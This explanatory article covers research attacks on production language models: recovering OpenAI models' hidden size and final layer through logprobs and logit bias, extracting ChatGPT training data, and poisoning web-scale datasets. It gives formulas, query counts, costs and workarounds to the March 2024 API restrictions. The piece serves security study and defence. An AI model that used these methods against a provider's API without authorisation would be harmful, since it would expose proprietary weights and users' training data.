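# Model stealing, training-data extraction and dataset poisoning: the ETH Zurich attacks and what developers changed

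## Who carried out these attacks, and what does a reader need to know to follow them?

Model stealing means working out a model's internal numbers, or copying its behaviour, by sending it queries. Training-data extraction means getting a model to output passages of the text it was trained on, and dataset poisoning means planting harmful examples in a dataset before anyone trains on it. Academics had studied these attacks for years, mostly on small models in their own laboratories. Between February 2023 and March 2024, researchers from ETH Zurich (a Swiss public university), Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and several other institutions published three papers that applied these attacks to commercial language models and to datasets that developers use.

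### The people and their affiliations

The ETH Zurich researchers behind these attacks are Florian Tramèr, an assistant professor of computer science, and the group he leads, the Secure and Private AI (SPY) Lab. The lab designs attacks that test a system's worst-case behavior, with the aim of making it safer. Tramèr took his doctorate at Stanford under Dan Boneh and then spent a year at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, according to the Foresight Institute's *Florian Tramer*, a short biography in his own words.

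"The ETH Zurich attacks" is a convenient label and a slightly misleading one, because most of the authors worked somewhere else. The poisoning paper came first: Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large image datasets. In November 2023 came the extraction of over ten thousand training examples from ChatGPT, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. The stealing paper followed four months later, when Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models for under $20. The papers print these affiliations:

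| Paper | Authors | ETH Zurich | Google DeepMind | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, poisoning | 9 | Tramèr, Daniel Paleka | 4 | Google, Nvidia, Robust Intelligence (1 each) |
| Nasr and colleagues, extraction | 10 | Tramèr | 7, of whom 3 also list a university | Cornell, UC Berkeley (1 each) |
| Carlini and colleagues, stealing | 14 | Tramèr, Paleka | 9 | University of Washington, OpenAI, McGill (1 each) |

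ETH researchers fill 5 of the 33 author places on the three papers, and Google DeepMind researchers fill 20. Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and Matthew Jagielski co-wrote all three papers, Carlini and Jagielski while at Google DeepMind. Carlini is first author of two and shares equal credit with Milad Nasr on the extraction paper, which lists Katherine Lee, also of Google DeepMind, as its senior author. Eric Wallace was at UC Berkeley for the extraction paper and at OpenAI, whose models were among the targets, for the stealing paper.

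### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4 has about 100,000. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The computation has a long part and a short part. Nearly all of the network goes into turning the input into a hidden state, a list of numbers that holds the model's internal summary of the text so far. The length of that list is the hidden dimension, which runs from 4,096 to 8,192 in the LLaMA models and gives a rough idea of a model's size. The last layer, the output projection matrix, then converts the hidden state into one raw score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits. Carlini and colleagues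 write the whole model as

f(p) = softmax(W · g(p))

where p is the prompt, g is everything up to the hidden state, and W is the output projection matrix, with a row for each token and a column for each hidden dimension.

Softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

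A logprob is the natural logarithm of such a probability, here −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The differences between the logprobs are the same as those between the logits. The logprobs don't reveal the logits' overall level, since logits of 12, 11 and 10 would have produced the same probabilities. Anyone who sees all the logprobs can therefore work out the logits, except for one unknown constant added to all of them.

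Some providers also let users set a logit bias, a number that the system adds to the logit of a chosen token before the softmax. A bias of 2 on the last token in the example raises its probability from 9% to 42%. Customers use the setting for routine purposes such as banning a word or restricting the model to a fixed list of answers.

### How training leaves text behind

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run the network over billions to trillions of tokens, much of it text from the web, and adjust its parameters (internal numbers, also called weights) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. This produces a base model, which will continue almost any text in the style of writing found on the internet.

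The developer then tunes the base model by training it further on examples of instructions and good answers. Developers often also train it on human ratings of its replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Tuning trains the model to respond like an assistant and to decline some requests. Researchers often call the result an "aligned" model, and in these papers the word means little more than that the model has been tuned in this way.

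Because pretraining teaches a model to predict existing text, some of that text can later be retrieved from it. Nasr and colleagues count a string from the training set as memorized if some prompt makes the model produce it word for word. They call memorization *discoverable* if the model completes a passage when prompted with the words that preceded it in the training data, a test that only someone with that data can run. They call it *extractable* if someone without the data can find a prompt that produces the passage. Extractable memorization is the one that matters for security, because OpenAI and Google keep their training sets secret.

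Researchers had already shown that extraction was possible on a small scale. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) recalls the 2020 work on GPT-2, a distant forerunner of ChatGPT. The team searched the web by hand for 1,800 candidate passages and confirmed 600 as memorized. They stopped checking there, so the 600 is a minimum, though people have since quoted it as the total. Carlini thinks the real rate was considerably higher. GPT-2 was also a base model, so the result left open whether tuning a base model into an assistant would eliminate the problem.

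In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters a small part of the training data. This may let them make the finished model misclassify a chosen image, for example, or plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary errors in the data do little harm because large networks tolerate a lot of random noise. But poisoned examples are chosen to push the model in one direction, so a very small share can be enough to change its behaviour.

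### What an API shows

The owners of commercial models keep the weights on their own computers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send text to the model and receive text back. They disclose little about the models themselves. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld even the model's size, citing competition and safety.

Before the stealing paper, several APIs returned more than text. A customer could request the logprobs of the few most likely tokens and could also set logit biases. OpenAI allowed biases on up to 300 tokens at a time, each bias between −100 and 100. Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned the complete list of logits, and much of their paper is about reconstructing that list from logprobs and logit biases.

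Recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The leading companies also hide this reasoning from API customers, partly so that competitors cannot train on it. According to research quoted in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026), the customer's program receives the reasoning as a block of encrypted text and sends it back with the next request.

### Model stealing in 2016

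Tramèr had studied how such interfaces leak information long before he joined ETH. He was at EPFL, the Swiss university in Lausanne, when *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) described attacks on the prediction services of Amazon and BigML. Customers of these services uploaded data, had a model trained on it, and could then query the model over the internet. The services returned a confidence value with each answer, and the attackers used these values to copy the model.

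The simplest case takes a few lines of algebra. In logistic regression, a basic kind of classifier, the confidence c for an input x is

c = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

and the model consists of nothing except the weights w, one for each of the d features of the input, and the offset β. Rearranging gives ln(c / (1 − c)) = w·x + β, a linear equation. An attacker who sends d + 1 random inputs gets d + 1 equations in d + 1 unknowns and can solve for the entire model.

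On Amazon's service, the team copied a model trained on a dataset of digits in 70 seconds with 650 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. Decision trees, which BigML offered, have no such equation, so the researchers wrote a search algorithm that used the confidence values to tell one path through the tree from another. It needed between 1,150 and 4,013 queries. The team ran these tests on models it had trained in its own accounts.

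Withholding the confidence values made models harder to steal but did not stop the attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked models that returned only the answer, they still produced copies that matched the target on more than 99% of inputs, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries. A language model's logprobs are the same sort of number as confidence values, but they cover tens of thousands of tokens instead of a handful of classes.

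In August 2026, the USENIX Security Symposium, where the paper had appeared, gave it a Test of Time Award. Thomas Ristenpart, a co-author, says in the University of Toronto's *Thomas Ristenpart receives USENIX Security Test of Time Award* that work to harden these interfaces is still unfinished.

"Stealing" a model can mean two things. One is making a copy that performs as well as the original on some task, usually by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The other is making a copy that gives the same output as the original on every input, which requires something close to the real parameters. The 2016 attacks aimed for the second kind of copy and achieved it for very small models. Few people expected this to work on large ones. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the blog post that accompanied the stealing paper, says that its authors had themselves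 dismissed such attacks as impractical.

### Disclosure, vulnerabilities and exploits

Security researchers who find a flaw usually practise responsible disclosure, which means they tell the affected party privately and give it time, often 90 days, before publishing. Nasr and colleagues discovered the ChatGPT flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. The team behind the stealing paper gave notice in December 2023 and published in March 2024. It got OpenAI's approval before taking any parameters and deleted the stolen data afterwards.

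The custom works less well for datasets. The poisoning team wrote to the maintainers of all ten datasets it had studied, but maintainers can correct only what they publish, not the copies people have already downloaded.

A vulnerability is an underlying flaw, and an exploit is one way of using it. In ordinary software, a programmer can often fix the flaw by correcting a faulty line of code, which stops every exploit that relied on it, but a trained model has no such line to correct. ChatGPT's vulnerability was that it had memorized a good deal of its training data, and the exploit was one kind of prompt that made it output the memorized text. Security Affairs reported the researchers' objection that OpenAI had stopped the prompt from working but had not fixed the memorization.

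### The complaint about toy attacks

Adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers can make machine learning systems fail, had an awkward reputation by the early 2020s, as some of its own researchers acknowledged. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, pointed to more than 2,300 papers in six years and to a survey in which almost 90% of organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models. In a talk the same year, *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini (2021) asked whether the field had any real attacks yet and urged colleagues to attack deployed systems.

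Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) measured the gap in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They read all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that the four top security conferences published from 2019 to 2021, and found that 80% ran their experiments on standard benchmarks. They also argued that criminals mostly use simple tricks, because these are cheap and work, so a company that ignores sophisticated attacks may be spending its money sensibly.

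Hyrum Anderson, who signed both of those critiques, later coauthored the poisoning paper, which reads like a reply to them. In it, Carlini and colleagues note that earlier researchers had assumed an attacker could already change the training data, and had asked how much damage would follow. Carlini and colleagues asked whether an attacker could get bad data in at all. All three papers also put a price on the attack, which partly answers the economic objection.

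This only partly answers the objection, which was about who attacks as well as what they attack. Researchers carried out these demonstrations, and in the stealing case they had the target's consent. When the poisoning team wrote its paper, it knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset.

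## How can queries to an API reveal a model's weights?

The stealing attack depends on the shape of W, the output projection matrix that turns a model's hidden state g(p) for a prompt p into logits. W has l rows (the vocabulary size) and h columns (the hidden dimension), and l is far larger than h. In a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 2,048, each prompt produces 100,000 logits, all computed from the 2,048 numbers in g(p).

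Carlini and colleagues found in 2020 that anyone who could see the logits could use this redundancy to recover W. They had no use for the idea until October 2023, when they realised that customers could work out the logits through the APIs of production models.

### Counting the hidden dimensions

To multiply W by a hidden state, the model scales each column of W by the corresponding entry of the hidden state and adds up the results. The logits for every prompt are therefore a mixture of the same h columns in different proportions, so every logit vector lies in the same h-dimensional subspace of an l-dimensional space. Similarly, each point on a flat sheet of paper held up in a room takes three coordinates to describe, although the sheet has only two dimensions.

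Take a toy model with five tokens and two hidden dimensions, and suppose that three prompts produce the hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0). Multiplying each row of W by each hidden state gives these logits:

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| E | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 | −5 |

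An outsider sees only the last three columns. The logits for prompt 3 are twice those for prompt 2, minus those for prompt 1 (for token D, 2 × 5 − 0 = 10). The logits for any further prompt would also be a mixture of those for the first two. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that one can pick without any being a mixture of the others. Here the rank is 2, the same as the hidden dimension.

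With a real model, the attacker sends more than h random prompts and stacks the logit vectors side by side in a matrix Q. The rank of Q then equals h unless the hidden states all fall in a smaller subspace, which is very unlikely with random prompts.

Computers store logits with limited precision, so in practice no column is an exact mixture of the others, and computing the rank exactly would give the wrong answer. The rank is usually estimated with the singular value decomposition, which factors Q into U · Σ · Vᵀ. It finds a set of perpendicular directions and measures how far the data extend along each one. These lengths, sorted from largest to smallest, are the singular values. For the toy table they are 14.9, 5.2 and 0. Rounding errors would turn the 0 into a small positive number, still far below 5.2.

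Carlini and colleagues estimate the hidden dimension by counting the singular values that come before the largest proportional drop from one value to the next. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the number of sizeable singular values grew with each new prompt until it levelled off at about 2,048.

An attacker who wants to learn only the size needs logits for only slightly more than h tokens, because that many rows of Q almost always have the same rank as the whole matrix.

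### Recovering W, up to a change of coordinates

The same decomposition also yields the matrix W, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix G. After dropping the near-zero singular values, the attacker multiplies U by Σ to get an l × h matrix equal to W · G.

In the toy case, the attacker could skip the decomposition and use the logits for prompts 1 and 2 as the two columns of a stolen matrix. This matrix is W · G, where the columns of G are the two prompts' hidden states, (1, 2) and (3, 1), which the attacker never saw. In the attacker's version, the three prompts have hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 2) instead of the real ones, but multiplying them by the stolen matrix still gives the correct logits.

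Further queries can't settle which version is the real one. For any invertible matrix S,

W · g(p) = (W · S) · (S⁻¹ · g(p))

so a second model with W · S as its last layer, and with earlier layers that produce S⁻¹ · g(p), would give the same answer to every prompt. One might object that the earlier layers of a transformer (the standard design of language models) may not be able to produce S⁻¹ · g(p). Carlini and colleagues prove that they can, at least for a large family of S. Each layer takes its input from the hidden state through one matrix and adds its output back through another, so one can build the change into the outgoing matrices and cancel it in the incoming ones.

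The proof limits what S can be. Nearly all current models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer. Because a rotation preserves length and a stretch does not, an outsider could in principle determine W up to a rotation, which leaves about h²/2 unknown numbers instead of h². The fixed length puts all the hidden states on a sphere, which W maps to an ellipsoid, so the attacker has to find the ellipsoid that fits the observed logits.

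Carlini and colleagues did this on a 14-million-parameter model, but the computation grows with the sixth power of h. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) estimates that collecting enough outputs would cost about $1,000 for OpenAI's small babbage-002 and more than $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. Fitting the ellipsoid of a typical 70-billion-parameter model would then take thousands of years, though the paper extrapolates this figure from runs with at most 256 dimensions and cautions against relying on it.

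For a large model, then, all of G stays unknown, but this leaves fairly little of W undetermined. With 100,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, W has about 205 million entries and G has 4.2 million, or 2% as many. The stolen matrix preserves linear relations between tokens, but not lengths and angles. In the toy model, row C is the sum of rows A and B, and the same holds in the stolen matrix, where (1, 3) + (2, 1) = (3, 4).

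Carlini and colleagues mention one possible way to find G. Companies usually store each weight of a large model in just 4 or 8 bits, so it can take only a limited set of values. Of the infinitely many candidates W · G, only one should consist entirely of allowed values. Finding it is a type of problem that is intractable in general, but particular cases may be easier, and the team left the question open.

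### Getting the logits from an API that hides them

OpenAI's API returned the logprobs of only the five likeliest tokens, but it also accepted a logit bias, and the combination was enough.

Let R be the likeliest token for some prompt, and let i be a token whose logit the attacker wants. The attacker adds a large bias B to token i, which pushes it into the top five, and the API returns two logprobs:

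y_i = z_i + B − log N

y_R = z_R − log N

Here z_i and z_R are the original logits, and N is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits after the bias. The attacker doesn't know N, but it is the same in both lines and drops out when one subtracts them:

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Suppose that B is 100 and the API returns a y_i of almost 0 and a y_R of −93. Then z_i − z_R = 0 + 93 − 100 = −7, so token i's logit is 7 below R's. The bias had lifted it from 7 below to 93 above, which is why token i took practically all of the probability. (Carlini and colleagues print the formula with the sign of B reversed. The version in Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, is correct.)

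With five logprobs per answer, one query can compare four tokens with R. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries per prompt and gives the attacker every logit minus an unknown constant, z_R. This constant differs from prompt to prompt, but the attacker can remove it by subtracting each prompt's average from its values. Because this operation is linear, the results still lie in a subspace of at most h dimensions.

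*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had already described a method that needs no logprobs. An attacker raises a token's bias until that token becomes the model's top choice. The smallest bias that achieves this equals the gap between the token's logit and that of the original top choice. Searching for that bias takes several queries per token, so access to logprobs greatly reduces the number of queries needed.

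Carlini and colleagues also derived a method that needs no reference token and so should recover five logits per query instead of four. In their tests it did worse than the method with a reference token, because it subtracts nearly equal numbers and loses precision. It needed 0.64 queries per logit instead of 0.25, and recovered 11.5 bits of each logit instead of 23.

OpenAI charged by the token, and gpt-3.5-turbo added about seven tokens of overhead to every query. To reduce the cost, the team used the biases to make the model repeat one token several times. The API returned a new set of logprobs at every position, so each position served as a new prompt. By their formula, ten repetitions cut the cost on gpt-3.5-turbo from 2.25 tokens per logit to 0.45.

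The other difficulty was that OpenAI's API gave slightly different logprobs when Finlayson and colleagues repeated a query, perhaps because several copies of the model ran on different hardware. They left the two most likely tokens unbiased and used the gap between their logprobs to tell which copy had answered. This works, but it leaves only three useful logprobs per query, and the attacker has to wait for the same copy to answer again. They estimated that this method would raise the number of calls needed for one full list of logits from 25,000 to 133,000.

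### How many queries it takes

To find the size of a model with 2,048 dimensions, an attacker needs roughly 2,048 logits for each of about 2,048 prompts, or 4.2 million logits. At four logits per query, that takes about 1.05 million queries. Carlini and colleagues report fewer than 4 million queries for babbage, an OpenAI model of exactly this size. The estimate is within their bound and leaves room for the extra prompts and tokens needed to see a clear drop in the singular values.

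Stealing the layer requires the logits of every token, not just 2,048 tokens. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, that takes 2,048 × 50,000 / 4, or 25.6 million queries, compared with the reported bound of 40 million.

### Tests on open models

Before trying the attack on OpenAI's models, the team ran it on six models whose weights are public. The table gives the size they recovered for each model and the error in the stolen matrix. To measure the error, they first chose the G that best aligned the stolen matrix with the real one, which requires access to the real matrix.

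| Model | True hidden dimension | Recovered | Error in W (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 0.00005 |

A randomly initialised matrix would have an error of about 0.02. The stolen ones are between 33 and 670 times closer than that.

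GPT-2 Small is the exception, where the attack measured 757 dimensions instead of the nominal 768. The team examined the model's hidden states directly for 10,000 queries and also found only 757 independent directions. When they ran the model at higher numerical precision, all 768 appeared, but the last dozen or so were far weaker than the rest. So the attack had correctly measured how many dimensions the model effectively uses.

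### Results on OpenAI's models

The team then turned to five models that OpenAI was offering on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | unpublished | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | unpublished | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

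OpenAI confirmed that all five recovered sizes were exactly right. It asked the team not to publish the two gpt-3.5-turbo sizes. The other three models were already deprecated, and their sizes had never been officially confirmed before.

The team stole the full layer only from ada and babbage. After alignment, the stolen matrices differed from the real ones by 0.0005 and 0.0007, about as much as in the GPT-2 tests. The team did not steal the layer from the other three models, to protect their weights, and instead used each model's size to estimate the cost. One sentence in the paper says the layer attack worked on all five models, but the notes to the results table and the team's blog post, which mentions only ada and babbage, contradict it. The $2,000 and $8,000 figures are therefore projections, although the method had worked on every model the team tried it on.

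Carlini and colleagues report that Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, but they published no measurements for it. Among production models, they had advance permission only for OpenAI's.

The logprobs from ada and babbage also revealed how the models rescale their hidden state. Language models generally use either LayerNorm or RMSNorm for this. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the entries, which removes one dimension, but most models then add a constant vector that hides the loss. Subtracting the average logit vector over all prompts removes the constant, and the number of singular values then falls by one for LayerNorm but not for RMSNorm. It fell for both ada and babbage, which indicates that they use LayerNorm. The team couldn't test gpt-3.5-turbo because they had deleted the data before they thought of this method.

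### One layer out of many

The output projection matrix is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B it has 32,000 × 8,192 entries, about 262 million, or 0.4% of the model's parameters, which is not enough to run a copy of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer, and they left open whether such attacks threaten developers more than distillation already does. But they suggested that knowing the layer might help with other attacks, or that changes in it might show how a provider's fine-tuning service works.

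The attack can't continue to the next layer down, because it relies on a mixture of two hidden states giving the same mixture of their logits. This property fails inside g, where each layer applies a nonlinear function between its matrices. Carlini and colleagues write that a single nonlinearity is enough to break the attack. They thought stealing a whole model would probably take something other than a direct extension of it.

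Researchers can recover weights from small networks despite a nonlinearity. They make tiny changes to the input and measure the output at high precision. But a language model's API accepts tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts, and it returns numbers of limited precision.

Work published in 2026 reaches further into the transformer, but always uses access that an ordinary API doesn't offer. A transformer's feed-forward blocks hold much of its knowledge and a large fraction of its parameters. Hasan and Vassilev (*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, 2026) attacked these blocks in small image classifiers. They used 8,193 queries to measure how a block's output curves as its input changes, and recovered the directions of the first layer's weights with an average alignment above 0.91, where 1 is perfect. They then kept these directions fixed and fitted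 the block's remaining parameters. Classifiers with the substitute block agreed with the originals on more than 92% of images.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) attacked the more complicated feed-forward blocks that many current language models use, with examples taken from small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. When the target computed in 64-bit precision, the typical error of the copies was below 1%. For a Qwen block running in 16-bit arithmetic, it rose to 4.6%, and only about 2% of the recovered weights matched the originals exactly.

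In both papers, the attacker feeds a chosen vector directly into the block and reads the vector that comes out. Hasan and Vassilev think an attacker could get this access if a company splits a model across machines and lets outsiders call one part separately. A normal API customer sees only the whole model's final output, and Shi and Fu write that recovering a block's responses from that output "remains unsolved".

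The other main component of a transformer is attention, which lets the model combine information from different positions in the text. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) prove that an outsider can learn a single attention head exactly, with a number of queries that grows as the square of its width. When the input is a sequence of only two vectors, the head's softmax reduces to the logistic function, and inverting it gives linear equations, much as in the 2016 attack on logistic regression. This proof, too, assumes that the attacker can submit any vectors. Real models run many heads side by side, and queries alone can't determine the parameters of these heads without further assumptions about the model, because different parameters can produce identical outputs for every input.

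None of this work reaches a second layer through an ordinary API.

### The same leak as a way to audit providers

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, at the University of Southern California, independently discovered the leak and also published in March 2024. They spent less than $1,000 to estimate the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo. Using nearly 6,000 outputs, they found a drop in the singular values between the 4,600th and 4,650th, and from this they guessed a dimension of 4,096.

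Finlayson and colleagues guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo had 4,096 dimensions, fewer than they measured, for two reasons. Faulty outputs can only add apparent dimensions, so 504 corrupted ones would make a 4,096-dimensional model look 4,600-dimensional, and developers traditionally choose powers of two. The second reason is weak, since babbage-002 has 1,536 dimensions and GPT-2 XL has 1,600. Outsiders can't check the guess against the confirmed figures, because OpenAI had those withheld and they belong to other versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. Finlayson and colleagues then inferred, with further guesswork, that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, as most known models of that width do. They warned that the total could be much higher if only part of the model runs for each token.

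They were mainly interested in what customers could do with the leak. The subspace that a model's outputs occupy works as a signature, because two different models almost never share one. They took an output from one saved training stage of Pythia-70M and compared it with the subspaces of several stages and of similar models. The output lay only in the subspace of the stage that had produced it, and not even in those of the stages saved just before and after.

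A customer could use this to detect unannounced changes to a model. If the logits for a prompt change but the subspace they lie in stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the whole subspace changes, the provider has retrained the full model. It may also be possible to recognise LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute and makes a low-rank change to the weights, but the researchers had no efficient method for this.

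An auditor could likewise catch a company that sells access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. A match between the API's subspace and the open model's would be strong evidence, though a mismatch would prove little because even slight fine-tuning moves the subspace.

Another weakness of the signature is that anyone who has mapped a model's subspace can invent logprobs that lie in it. For this reason, the same researchers turned to the ellipsoid in 2025. Someone who holds the parameters of the last layer can easily check whether an output lies on the model's ellipsoid, while a forger, as far as anyone knows, would first have to fit the ellipsoid, which takes far more work. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a law that makes providers deposit their ellipsoids with a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful output and the provider denied having produced it, the third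 party could check. They concede that forgery is possible with enough resources, and that the scheme falls far short of a cryptographic guarantee. It also needs an API that returns logprobs.

The two teams disagreed about what providers should do. Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a vulnerability and reported it, and OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta called it a feature. They argued that knowing a model's hidden dimension doesn't help a competitor build a better one, that customers benefit from being able to check what they are paying for, and that providers didn't need to change their APIs.

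## What did OpenAI and Google change after the model-stealing attack, and how well does it hold?

OpenAI and Google stopped customers from combining logit bias with logprobs in the way the attack required. Carlini and colleagues built a working attack in November 2023. In December they notified every provider they knew to be vulnerable, along with several popular services that weren't, in case a variant worked on them. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the team published the attack later that month.

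Anthropic had nothing to change, because its API had never offered logit bias. All of the team's methods for reconstructing logits need that setting.

### What changed in March 2024

Carlini and colleagues suggested that providers let customers set a logit bias or see logprobs, but not both in one query. OpenAI had done something similar in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining logprobs with "echo", a setting that made the API repeat the customer's prompt. With both switched on, the API returned logprobs for every position in the prompt, so an attacker could have collected many sets from one long prompt instead of paying for many queries.

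Judging by customers' reports, the 2024 change was less strict than a ban. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer whose code had stopped working found that a bias still affected which token the model produced, but no longer affected the returned logprobs. The API now reports logprobs as if the customer had set no bias.

An attacker can still make the model produce an unlikely token by giving it a bias of 100, but the list of top logprobs now shows the tokens that were most likely before the bias, with their original logprobs. The biased token appears in the list only if it was already among them.

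Google took the same approach, according to Carlini and colleagues, who don't describe its version in detail.

The customer in that thread had used large biases to make the API report probabilities for a chosen set of tokens. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a customer wanted to remove certain tokens from the list and sample from the rest, which no longer worked either. According to the second thread, the API now returned up to 20 logprobs instead of five, which partly made up for this. A program that sorts reviews into positive and negative only needs the probabilities of two words, and both will usually be among the top 20.

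A milder restriction might not have been enough. Carlini and colleagues considered an API that returns only the likeliest token's logprob and allows only two bias values, 0 and −1. An attacker can still learn the probability p of any other token by sending the query twice, once with a bias of −1 on that token and once without. The bias shrinks the token's exponential to 37% of its former size, which reduces the sum of all the exponentials by a fraction 0.63p and slightly raises the likeliest token's logprob. If p is 1%, the rise is about 0.006, and the attacker can calculate p from it. For very rare tokens the rise is lost to rounding error, and on average the method recovered only 6.1 bits of each logit, compared with 23 for the main attack. The method fails if the bias doesn't affect the returned logprobs, as is now the case at OpenAI.

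### What the attack costs without logprobs

Without useful logprobs, an attacker can still search for the bias at which each token becomes the model's top choice. If the gap between two logits is at most 32, halving the range ten times locates it to within about 0.03. Carlini and colleagues sped this up by searching for many tokens' biases at once. They compared these methods with the original attack:

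| Method | Logprobs needed | Queries per logit | Bits recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main attack | Top five | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| One token at a time | None | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Best parallel search | None | 3.7 | 18.0 |

The best search needs about 15 times as many queries as the main attack, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that it would cost about ten times as much. At that rate, stealing the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 would have cost about $80,000 instead of $8,000, which a company could still afford. The number of queries may be a bigger obstacle. For a model with 4,096 hidden dimensions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the attacker would need about 1.5 billion queries, or a thousand a second for more than two weeks, and the provider would have a good chance of noticing.

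Carlini and colleagues calculate that their search method is within a factor of two of the best possible, so better search methods won't help much. That calculation covers only what an attacker can learn about the differences between logits. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) found that rounding errors from adding the bias can also reveal the logits' overall level, which even a complete list of logprobs doesn't reveal. They tested this on small models and open-source serving software, not on commercial APIs, and proposed that providers subtract the largest logit before adding any bias.

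The only attack Carlini and colleagues ran on OpenAI's models was the main one, so the tenfold figure is an estimate. Such gaps in testing are common. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies on the security of language models sold as services and found that researchers test defences on production services less than half as often as they test attacks.

### The other proposed defences

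Providers could have removed logit bias altogether. This would have stopped every version of the attack, but it would also have ended customers' routine uses of the setting and researchers' use of it to imitate the effects of fine-tuning without retraining the model. Carlini and colleagues also suggested replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, so that customers could still ban words but no longer favour them. The list would have to be short, because a customer who could ban thousands of tokens and then see the logprobs of the next five could work through the whole vocabulary a few tokens at a time.

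Adding noise to the logits would spoil the attacker's measurements but also make the logprobs less useful to everyone else. Carlini and colleagues ran only preliminary experiments on how much noise a provider would need to add.

A limit on the number of biased queries per prompt looks less disruptive to customers, since few honest ones send the same prompt hundreds of times with different biases. The attacker needs at least as many logits per prompt as the model has hidden dimensions, so a low enough limit would prevent the attack. But a limit based on the model's real size would reveal that size. The provider would also have to record and pool every customer's queries, because an attacker could spread the work over many accounts, and the pooled records would create privacy risks. Providers could also use software to detect suspicious patterns of queries, but attackers have often found ways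 around it.

Two proposals change the model instead of the API. The attack works because the last layer turns a short vector into a much longer one. One proposal would split that layer into two, with a nonlinear function between them and an intermediate vector longer than the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the second layer would have more than 10 billion parameters, which Carlini and colleagues concede isn't efficient.

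The easier proposal is to add extra columns to W after training, at right angles to the real ones, and feed them random noise at every step. The noise has to be weak enough to barely affect the answers, but strong enough to produce believable singular values. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, look like a model with 1,024. But it mainly hides the model's size, and the columns of the real layer would still lie within the subspace that the attacker recovers.

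### What 20 logprobs still reveal

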